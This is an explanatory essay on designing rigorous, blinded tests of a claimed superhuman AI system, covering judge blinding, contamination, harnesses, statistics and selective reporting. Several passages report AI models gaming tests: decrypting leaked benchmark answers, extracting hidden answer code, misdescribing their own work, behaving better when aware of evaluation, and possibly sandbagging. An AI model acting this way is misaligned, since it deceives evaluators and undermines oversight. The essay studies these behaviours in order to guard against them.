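Some people recognise AI text almost without error. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer had readers decide whether a person or a language model had written each of 300 articles. Five readers often used language models for their own writing, and their majority vote was right for 299 articles, which gives a blinding index of about 0.99. They noticed words and phrases typical of AI, formulaic structure and an even, formal tone. Paraphrasing the text or instructing the model to write more like a human rarely fooled them. People who seldom used such models did little better than chance.

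Many of the specialists who judge S's plans will use language models every day, so the testers should expect some of these judges to be this good. Recruiting only people who avoid AI would reduce the problem but exclude many of the best judges.

Software can find clues that people miss. *Turing-like tests for language and vision*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, reports that even simple AI judges were better than people at telling human responses from machine ones. The testers of S can therefore train a program on some of the masked practice plans and have it guess who wrote the rest. If the program is right far more often than chance, the testers know, before recruiting any judges, that clues remain.

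Since instructing a model to write like a human works badly, it may be better to make the teams' plans read like S's. A language model unrelated to S rewrites every plan in one style, and a person checks each new version against the original. All the plans then look machine-written, so judges can no longer identify S's work by its style. Whoever wrote each plan must also approve the new version, because the rewriting could fix a team's muddled argument or spoil a subtle one of S's.

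### Blind verdicts that turned out wrong

Chenglei Si and co-authors used a similar method in their experiment for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They collected research ideas about language models from human experts and an AI system, and put them all into the same format and style. There were 49 ideas from people, 49 from the AI and 49 that a human expert had selected from the AI's output. The AI had generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

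The 79 expert researchers who reviewed the ideas did not know whether an idea came from a person or the AI. On average, they rated the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. They rated the AI's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent around 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. The AI had produced 24 of these ideas and people had produced the other 19. Another 58 reviewers then judged the finished projects, again without knowing whose ideas they were. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. On many measures, the human ideas now scored higher.

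The first reviewers were judging proposals, which turned out to be a poor guide to the research, and nothing suggests that knowing the source biased them. The AI models of 2024 are long out of date, so we can learn little about S from the reversal, but the judges of S's plans could make the same mistake. To check, the testers could pick some pairs of plans at random and have laboratories carry them out. This would take a lot of work, since even the 43 small projects took researchers well over 4,000 hours.

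Quick verdicts may be even less reliable. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of the company, posted five pairs of answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 without saying which was which. His followers voted and preferred GPT-4 in four of the five pairs. Karpathy had preferred GPT-4.5 every time. He thought GPT-4's answers looked fine at first but seemed formulaic on closer reading.

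The models' names couldn't have influenced the voters. But Karpathy knew which answers came from the newer model, so he may have been the biased one. The poll shows which answers a self-selected crowd liked at a glance, and careful readers might choose differently. The judges of S's plans should therefore be paid to spend several hours on each pair, and should write down each plan's most serious weakness before choosing.

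### When quality gives the system away

The company could object that masking is bound to fail if its claim is true. Whatever the format, judges would recognize S as the author of a plan that solves a problem no specialist can solve. Critics could then dismiss every large win by saying the judges must have known S produced the work.

Drug trials face the same difficulty, because patients who recover often guess that they got the real drug. A guess based on recovery is less worrying than one based on a side effect such as a dry mouth, because the recovery may simply mean that the drug works. The testers of S can make a similar distinction by showing a separate group of readers only the routine parts of each plan, such as the budget and the equipment list, which reveal S's style but little of its skill. If those readers guess no better than chance while the judges of the full plans reach an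 index of 0.4, the judges probably recognised S by its ideas. The panel with swapped labels then shows how much that recognition added to S's win rate.

Stronger opponents also make quality a less useful clue to who wrote a plan. The teams of twelve people with 160 hours each will write some excellent plans, and an older AI model can contribute some poor ones, so a judge who reads an excellent plan can't be sure S wrote it. This helps hide S if it has a moderate lead, but not if its plans are far better than anything the largest teams can produce.

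If S is that far ahead, the testers can rely on results instead of opinions. Suppose S and a team each design a catalyst. Laboratory staff who don't know who designed which make both and measure how much each speeds up a reaction. It doesn't matter if someone recognises S's design, because their opinion of it doesn't affect the speed of the reaction.

Philosophy and long-term strategy have no such result to measure. A judge in these fields who finds S's work unlike anything a human would write may have recognised its superiority or mistaken strangeness for depth.

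## Controlling what the tested system knows and what help it gets

Testers would learn little about S, even from perfectly masked plans, if an employee of the company had supplied the ideas or if the answers were in S's training data. They therefore need a control for each way that S's result could mislead them, and a way to detect when that control has failed.

| Control | Error it prevents | Sign that it has failed |
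|---|---|---|
| New, unpublished topics | S repeats work from its training data | S does much better on older topics of equal difficulty |
| No internet access | S looks up the answer during the test | A plan uses a result that is only available online |
| Frozen model and settings | The company improves S halfway through | A later run with the same settings gives a very different win rate |
| Complete logs and no hints | S gets credit for a person's ideas | The log has gaps or unplanned messages |
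| Fixed harness and budget | Readers credit the model with what software or money achieved | Another harness gives a very different score |
| A written rule on cheating | S gets credit for an answer it obtained by breaking the rules | The result depends heavily on how the testers count the cheating |
| A plain statement of the test's purpose | S misjudges what the test rewards | S does worse when the same task carries a test label |

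### Keeping the answers away from the system

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data or in anything it can look up. Testers can guard against it by using questions whose answers nobody has published, as First Proof did. In its first round, the organisers also posted their answers encrypted. The posting date shows that the answers existed before any system tried the questions, and no system can read them without the key.

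The key has to stay secret, though. In March 2026 Russell Coleman of Anthropic described cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, during a web research test called BrowseComp, worked out which test it was taking, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. The means of decrypting them was public too. The model could not have done this without internet access. S needs scientific literature to write its plans, but the testers can supply that in an offline library like the one in Epoch AI's Erdős test.

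Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its maker's servers. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, therefore keeps two secret sets of puzzles. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as "theoretically free from leakage". ARC Prize tests commercial models on the other, semi-private set, and requires their makers to agree not to retain the data. It gives the models no web search, because a search could expose a secret task online. It still expects some leakage, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

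ARC Prize checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. A model that has memorised the public tasks should do worse on semi-private tasks of the same difficulty. If that gap narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked as well. But the gap also disappears when a model becomes good enough to solve nearly every task in both sets, so a narrowing gap is ambiguous evidence of a leak.

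The testers of S can instead split topics by date. Suppose S's training data ended in June, and S wins 78% of comparisons on topics from before June and 62% on equally difficult later ones. The 16-point difference suggests that the training data included some of the older topics, or work that depended on them, so the testers should count only the newer ones. They have to trust the company about the cutoff date unless they can inspect its records.

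A new problem may also be solvable with a published technique. Tamara Kolda, an applied mathematician who contributed a problem to First Proof's first round, found that two AI systems had solved it with a published technique that wasn't in her own solution. Neither system cited the source. Kolda says in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that she suspected a known result only because the two solutions were so similar, and that she then had to track it down herself. Mathematicians often use known techniques, so this wasn't cheating, but it made the problem a weaker test of originality than it had seemed.

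The same caution applies to an example from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could not have memorised that challenge, but its training data very probably included a lot about the first Slay the Spire.

### Logs, frozen settings and hints

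First Proof's rules forbid human mathematical input. According to the introduction to Kolda's essay, OpenAI said it had attempted the first ten problems with "limited human supervision" and that its staff "sometimes suggested retrying strategies that appeared fruitful in earlier attempts".

Such a suggestion can matter a great deal even if it contains no mathematics. If a problem has 16 plausible approaches, one of which works, a system that has time to try only two at random has a 12.5% chance of finding the right one. If an employee who has seen earlier attempts narrows the list to four, the chance rises to 50%. The employee doesn't have to know the answer or intend to help, just as von Osten didn't intend to help his horse.

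The company should therefore hand over a timestamped log of every instruction, reply, tool call and restart, and someone independent should read it. Such a log would probably have settled how much of the Riemann proof was Alpöge's. It would also show how many attempts the company had discarded. ARC Prize publishes replays of the games that models play in its tests, along with the settings it used.

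Logs also help when a system misdescribes its own work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes how the numbers that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 claimed to have used differed from the ones in its code. An automatic grader had flagged the model for cheating, but the model's explanations seemed so honest that peralice, a forum writer, at first thought the grader was wrong.

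Freezing the settings ensures that every result comes from the same system. Soon after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Adding this proof to Astra's test scores would mix the results of two different systems.

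A model's published score can come from a version that nobody can buy. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. To prevent such confusion, the company behind S can publish a digital fingerprint of the model's files, the prompt and the harness before the test. The fingerprint will no longer match if anyone changes even one character.

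### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are small two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, ARC Prize published scores for the model with two harnesses. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, shows the result and the cost at each level of reasoning effort.

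| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

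With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. The change of harness made far more difference than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter at the lowest effort setting than with the standard harness at the highest.

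OpenAI had complained about this in July, saying that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI said the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

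The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface. Many outlets reported Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW, which had made this mistake itself, notes that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, against Sol's 7.8%.

The 99.9% figure is fairer for a comparison with humans. The people who played the games could remember their thinking from the previous move, so a model that loses its reasoning faces a harder test. A claim about S also concerns the whole tested system, including its memory and software as well as the model.

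The people who build a special harness may do the thinking for the system being tested. The Decoder reports that, with a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The adapter seems to avoid this problem because it applies the same general memory features to every game, and any developer can use them.

Neither score supports a claim of superintelligence. ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96.0% of levels. This does not show that it beats the best players. A system scoring 99.9% also has almost no room to show further improvement.

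The 99.9% is also the best of six results with the same harness. The other five are all above 96%, so the choice of setting hardly matters here, but with the standard harness the best and worst settings differ by 45 points. The company behind S should therefore register one harness, one effort level and one budget, and the testers need to enforce the budget. ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, yet each of the twelve results in the table cost more than that.

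### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A system can also get a correct answer by breaking the rules. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw this when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR counts a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it.

On some tasks, Sol exploited flaws in the test software or used forbidden methods. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it counted those attempts.

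| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

A smaller example shows why the estimates differ. If a system solves four of ten tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three, it scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if those three tasks are left out. The first rule assumes that the system couldn't have solved the three tasks honestly, though it may have cheated because that was easier. The second gives it credit for a skill that the test wasn't measuring. The third can overstate its ability, because a system may be most likely to cheat on the hardest tasks. METR found that discarding the attempts left it with no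 data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the middle interval is over five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. For the test of S, the two sides can agree beforehand that a plan counts as a loss if S cheated on it, for example by getting hold of the team's plan. This gives S no reason to cheat, but the win rate may then understate S's skill. The testers should therefore close the loophole and give S a new topic of the same kind, then publish the win rate with and without the replacement.

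### Whether the subject can be blind

Peralice told models that a task they often cheated on was part of a benchmark measuring their behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, observers would see much less cheating in an announced test than in ordinary use.

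"Evaluation awareness" is researchers' term for a model's ability to recognise a test. This ability makes it uncertain whether S, the subject of the experiment, can be blind in the way a patient in a drug trial is.

Recent measurements suggest that it will be very difficult to hide from a system that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), twelve models read the records of 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered questions about where each came from. For a random pair of one test record and one real record, the weakest models rated the test record as more test-like 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

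Making tasks realistic may not do much to hide a test from the model. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 records from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. The model almost always described a task as practical when asked about its purpose, but usually identified it as coming from a benchmark when asked about its origin. However, the study questioned models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may never otherwise consider whether it is in one.

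Studies disagree on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic did little to estimate the size or direction of the effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and co-authors in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

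A study at OpenAI may explain part of the disagreement. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test was meant to measure whether the models respected warnings. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they guessed this, and in 22.8% of those in which they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions.

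Models that guess the purpose correctly might also be better at the task, so this comparison doesn't prove that the guess mattered. But Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the right purpose raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

S may also write a worse plan because it misunderstands the test. If it mistakes a chemistry topic for a check on whether it gives dangerous advice, it may leave out the details that would have persuaded the judges. It could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the concern that a model could do this to appear less dangerous than it is. A model might sandbag because it learned from its training data, for example, that people restrict systems with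 high scores. In either case, a low win rate would not show that S could not write better plans.

Hiding the test from S would also conflict with hiding S from the judges. The strict template that masks the authors could reveal the test to S, since every request would have the same format. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) deals with the same difficulty, and Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a simulation that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

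It therefore seems better to tell both S and the teams that this is a test, what it measures and how the judges will decide. To find out how much S's awareness of being tested matters, the testers can present some topics as ordinary work requests, with the company's agreement, and compare S's plans for those topics with its plans for topics openly labelled as tests. If the judges rate both groups of plans equally, awareness probably makes little difference to S's plans. Otherwise, the testers should report both results.

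### A system can hide an ability but not fake one

The tested system can do worse than its best on any task, but it can't produce the right answer to a well-guarded problem without some way of finding it. If the answer is a random-looking ten-digit number, a guess has one chance in ten billion of being right. Once the testers have ruled out leaks, hints and cheating, a correct answer shows that the system can solve the problem, whatever it believed about the test. If it answers wrongly or refuses, the testers learn only that it did not solve the problem on that occasion.

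A multiple-choice score far below chance can sometimes reveal that a system is hiding what it knows. Psychologists use a similar method with patients who may be faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, random guessing would get about 25 right. The chance of getting five or fewer by guessing is about one in 8.5 million, so a system that scores this low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But most low scores are not below chance, and lack of ability explains those as well as concealment does.

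Confident false claims can win judges over more easily when they assess research plans than when they grade problems with a single right answer, so a high win rate may overstate S's skill as a scientist. This is another reason to have laboratories carry out some of the plans.

Losing in most fields would be strong evidence that S is not superintelligent only if S was trying to win. The company has a strong incentive to get S to perform well, which makes an accidental poor performance less likely but doesn't rule out S underperforming on purpose. The company's registered claim would fail either way, because it is a prediction about which plans the judges will prefer. A government that wanted to know whether S could be dangerous would learn much less from the loss, since S might do better when it has a different reason to try.

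## How many tasks are needed and how to analyse the results

S can also win or lose by luck. On a test of ten chemistry topics, a system that wins 60% of comparisons in the long run will win eight or more about 17% of the time, and its makers could then announce a win rate of at least 80%. The testers need enough topics to make such lucky results rare.

### From 83 topics to 97 working years

If the judges' majority verdict on each topic counts as one win or one loss, two numbers determine the size of the test. The false-pass rate is the chance that a system with a true win rate of only 60%, the agreed bar, passes anyway. Testers usually accept 5%. Power is the chance that a system as good as the company predicts, with a true win rate of 75%, passes. With a power of 90%, the standard formula for the number of topics in one field gives

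n = ((1.645 × √(0.60 × 0.40) + 1.282 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.75 − 0.60))² ≈ 82.3.

The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the margins, in standard deviations, that limit the risk of a false pass to 5% and the risk of a false failure to 10%. The square roots measure how much a single verdict varies by chance. The testers need 83 topics, and S passes the field if it wins at least 58 of them, or 70%. The required score is above 60% to allow for chance.

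Halving the difference between the two win rates roughly quadruples the number of topics needed to detect it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a similar formula for comparing two AI models on the same questions. In its invented but realistic example, detecting a 3-percentage-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions.

However, S has to pass in all ten fields. If it has a 90% chance in each, its chance of passing them all is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. For a 90% chance overall, it needs a chance of about 98.95% in each field. This raises the 1.282 in the formula to 2.309 and the number of topics to 145 per field, or 1,450 in total. Each topic takes a team of specialists 120 hours, so the human baseline takes 174,000 hours. That is about 97 working years at 1,800 hours a year, and it costs about $26 million at $150 an hour.

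The false-pass rate doesn't need a similar correction. If S is no better than 60% in one field and certain to pass the other nine, it has a 5% chance of passing the test. If it is that weak in two fields, it has to pass both by luck, and the chance drops to 0.25%.

### Why a company might prefer a small test

With 83 topics per field, a system that deserves to pass fails 65% of the time, so if S fails, the company can say it was unlucky and may well be right. A critic might think S's true win rate is equally likely to be 75% in every field or 60% in every field. A system with a 60% win rate almost always fails, so after S fails, the critic should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to about 61%. If the test had 145 topics per field, a failure would raise that probability to about 91%.

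Smaller tests are even worse. With 20 topics per field, S needs 17 wins to keep the false-pass rate below 5%. A system with a true win rate of 75% would reach 17 wins in a given field 22.5% of the time, and in all ten fields about once in three million tests. It would almost certainly fail, so a failure would not show whether the company's prediction was right. A company that expects S to fail therefore has a reason to ask for a small test, and can present it as a concession to the testers' budget. The testers should publish the test's statistical power beforehand, so that readers know how informative a failure would be.

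### Cheaper designs

Testing fewer fields saves money and can still expose a system with many weaknesses, but it is likely to miss a weakness in a single field. The company commits itself to all ten fields, and once it has frozen S, the testers draw three at random. An overall power of 90% then takes 113 topics in each field, 339 in total, and about 23 working years. If S is weak in only one of the ten fields, there is a 70% chance that the draw misses it. If S is weak in five, the chance of missing all five is only 8%.

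The testers could also look at the results as they come in and stop early. But they must not repeat the usual 5% test after every topic and stop the first time S passes, because each repeat gives S another chance to pass by luck. With no limit on the number of topics, even a system at exactly 60% would eventually pass.

A valid stopping rule works like a fair bet. S starts each field with a score of 1. Each win multiplies the score by 0.75/0.60 = 1.25, and each loss multiplies it by 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. For a system with a true win rate of 60%, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If S passes the field when its score reaches 20, the false-pass rate is therefore at most 5%, however often the testers check the score. S would pass with 39 wins in 51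 topics, for example, because its score would be about 21.

If the score falls to 1/100, S has failed to pass, and the testers can end the whole test. By the same reasoning, a system with a true win rate of 75% has at most a 1% chance of reaching that score in each field, so the overall power is still about 90%. Such a system needs an average of about 60 topics per field instead of 145, which reduces the baseline from 97 working years to about 40. Drawing three fields as well reduces it to about 12 years.

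The disadvantage is that nobody knows in advance how many specialists to hire. A system with a true win rate of 68%, between the bar and the prediction, would need about 140 topics on average and sometimes far more. The testers therefore need to set a maximum number of topics, after which the field counts as undecided. This limit reduces the test's power somewhat. The win rate observed when S passes also tends to be higher than the true rate, because the test is more likely to stop during a lucky run.

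AI judges may also reduce the amount of human judging needed, but the testers have to calibrate them on pairs that humans have also judged. Suppose an AI judge picks S's plan in 85% of the pairs where the human judges prefer S, and in 35% of those where they prefer the team. If humans would prefer S 60% of the time, the AI judge will pick S in 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 35% = 65% of pairs. The testers can recover the human rate from the AI judge's 65% by reversing the calculation: (65 − 35) / (85 − 35) = 0.6. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) used a small human-labelled sample to correct AI judgments of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models. With a tenth of the data used for calibration, the correction reduced the bias in all six models' win rates.

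The correction removes the bias but not the extra noise. If a system's true win rate is 75%, the AI judge would pick it in 72.5% of pairs, so the 15-point difference that the test has to detect shrinks to 7.5 points. The testers would need about 328 topics per field for 90% power, instead of 83. This makes the AI judge a poor choice for S, because each topic takes the team 120 hours, while five human judges take only 20 hours in total to judge a pair, at four hours each.

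AI judges are more useful when the work takes little effort to produce. Arena, as the website is now called, uses one to rate new models in under an hour. It trained the judge on millions of human votes, and reports that the judge picks the better of two models over 90% of the time when the models are more than 10 rating points apart. Arena still updates these scores once enough people have voted. A judge of research plans could not be trained the same way, because nobody has millions of expert verdicts on such plans.

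### The rule of three

Some claims allow no failures. The company might say that S never invents a citation, and S might then write 300 plans without inventing one. At the usual 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be up to about 1%. If S invented a citation in 1% of its plans, it would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of producing 300 plans with no invented citations. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tasks.

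Similar arithmetic limits what success in ten fields shows about "virtually all" fields. If the testers draw the ten at random from a long list and S is good enough in every one, it could still fall short in about 26% of the list, because a system that did so would have about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) of being good enough in all ten. (The rule of three would give 30%, but it is inaccurate for small numbers.) Reducing the 26% to 5% would take 59 fields. To keep a 90% chance that a deserving system passes in all of them, the testers would need about 190 topics in each, which would take the specialists roughly 750 working years. If the company chose the fields itself, success in them would set no such limit for the rest.

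### Counting the same evidence twice

These calculations assume that every topic is independent. Questions about the same text or written by the same team often aren't independent. Miller cites DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Allowing for this made the margin of error about three times as large, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

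The teams competing with S cause the same problem. Using a new team for every topic would require 435 specialists per field, so each team will probably write several plans, and a weak team will lose most of its comparisons. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, gives the design effect, survey statisticians' correction for this: 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of results per group and ρ is the correlation between them. If 29 teams write five plans each and ρ is 0.25, the design effect is 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, so the 145 topics provide only as much information as about 73 independent ones. *GYROval* also cites a rule of thumb that the usual methods of estimating this uncertainty need about 50 groups, so even a corrected margin of error based on 29 teams could be too small.

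Judges' verdicts can mislead an analyst in the same way. If five judges read each pair, a field has 725 verdicts but only 145 topics. If the correlation between verdicts on the same pair is 0.25, the design effect is again 2. An analyst who treats all 725 verdicts as independent will then report a margin of error about 70% as large as it should be.

The analysis also has to account for how often the judges disagree. The agreement between graders in GDPval suggested that a single expert picks the better piece of work about 82% of the time. If judges err independently, a majority of three is right 91% of the time and a majority of five 96%. If S's plan is better on 85% of topics, it would win about 72% of comparisons with one judge per pair and 82% with five. The two sides therefore have to register the number of judges along with the bar. Adding judges doesn't correct a mistake they all share,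 such as favouring confident prose.

### Choosing what to publish

Blinding the judges doesn't help if the company chooses which results to publish. Arena's voters don't know which models they are comparing, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased models there, saw the ratings privately and published only the best. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. According to the paper's conference abstract, the one model made public afterwards took second place.

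To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere, where several of the researchers worked. The copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their ratings is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes the best of 27 ratings benefits from this noise. Each copy's margin of error was about 20 points either way, so we would expect the best of 27 identical models to score about 20 points too high.

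The size of the real advantage is uncertain. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points, although their summary gives about 100 points for only 10 variants. Arena replied that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead is expected to win 51.6% of comparisons, and one with a 50-point lead 57%.

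Arena also argued that the bias vanishes as new votes arrive. This is true of the part due to luck, since a lucky model is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. A variant that voters really prefer will keep its lead, but it may not be the model released to the public. Arena's team said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

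Arena has since adopted part of the remedy. Under a policy published in April (Arena, 2026), it labels a rating based on pre-release votes "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A company that puts a model on Arena before release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. Arena still lets companies test several variants and reports the results only to them, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts preceded a published rating.

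If the company ran 27 variants of S, each with a true win rate of 60%, on the same 83 chemistry topics, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 75%. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, which lowers this chance. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants can call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. On that basis, the chance of a false pass would be roughly 23% to 62%, still far above 5%.

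The testers can prevent this by using new topics, much as Arena uses new votes. The company may try as many variants as it likes on practice topics, but it has to choose one before the test, and only that variant's results on the new topics count.

The top score in a large field is usually inflated by luck, even when no results are hidden. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 173 models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They estimate that luck added 0.9 points to the two leaders' scores of 79.2%. The typical new record in 2025 was only 0.8 points above the old one, and they could not statistically separate the top 13 models.

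Even a huge number of votes may not reliably show which of two closely matched models is better. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first on Arena. The researchers had searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would rarely have this effect.

A company can also choose its fields after seeing the results. If it tests S in 30 fields where the true win rate is exactly 60%, there is a 79% chance that S passes in at least one. The company could then announce that S has beaten specialists in, say, geology. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing AI models, guards against this by correcting for every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of fields, so S would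 need a result in geology that would occur by luck less than 0.17% of the time. The company also has to disclose all 30 fields, and preregistration makes it much harder to hide any.

### Pass, fail or undecided

In the full test, with 145 independent topics per field, S needs about 97 wins (67%) to pass a field. Falling short of 97 doesn't show that its true win rate is below 60%, so the testers need a separate threshold for failure. With ten fields, S has ten chances to fail one through bad luck. To keep the overall risk of a wrongful fail to about 5%, the testers allow 0.5% per field, which means S fails a field with 71 wins (49%) or fewer.

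Results between the thresholds are undecided, which doesn't mean that the system nearly passed. A system that wins 75% in every field has about a 10% chance of ending up undecided. One that only equals the specialists in one field and wins 75% in the others has about a 57% chance, and otherwise almost always fails. An undecided result can also count against the company's prediction. If S wins 90 of its 145 comparisons in chemistry, its true rate could be just above 60%, but a system with a true rate of 75% would do that badly in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. The testers may add new topics to settle an undecided field only under a rule they registered beforehand, since otherwise the company could keep asking for more until S passed by chance.

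| Verdict | Result | What one may say | What one may not say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | At least 97 wins in every field | In these ten fields, the judges prefer S's plans to those of three specialists with 40 hours each more than 60% of the time | S is superintelligent, or would keep its lead against larger teams or in other fields |
| Fail | 71 wins or fewer in at least one field | The company's registered claim is false | S is worse than the specialists, or could not do better under other conditions |
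| Undecided | Any other result | The test did not settle whether S's win rate exceeds 60% in every field | S passed because it did well in most fields, or the test refuted the claim |

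## Access, independence and time: why such tests are rarely run

The specialists' plans in the full test of S would cost about $26 million, which a large AI company could easily pay. Anthropic, for example, expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But testers also need access to the model, independence from its developer and competent judges, and they have to finish before the model is out of date.

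### Permission to test and to publish

Anyone can pay to use a model that is on sale, and First Proof refused to test any other kind. But a company may make its boldest claim about a model it hasn't released, such as the internal OpenAI model behind the proposed Navier–Stokes proof. Outsiders can test such a model only on the developer's terms.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. In return, METR got access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. An earlier review of this kind did not change METR's conclusions, but METR removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request (METR, 2025).

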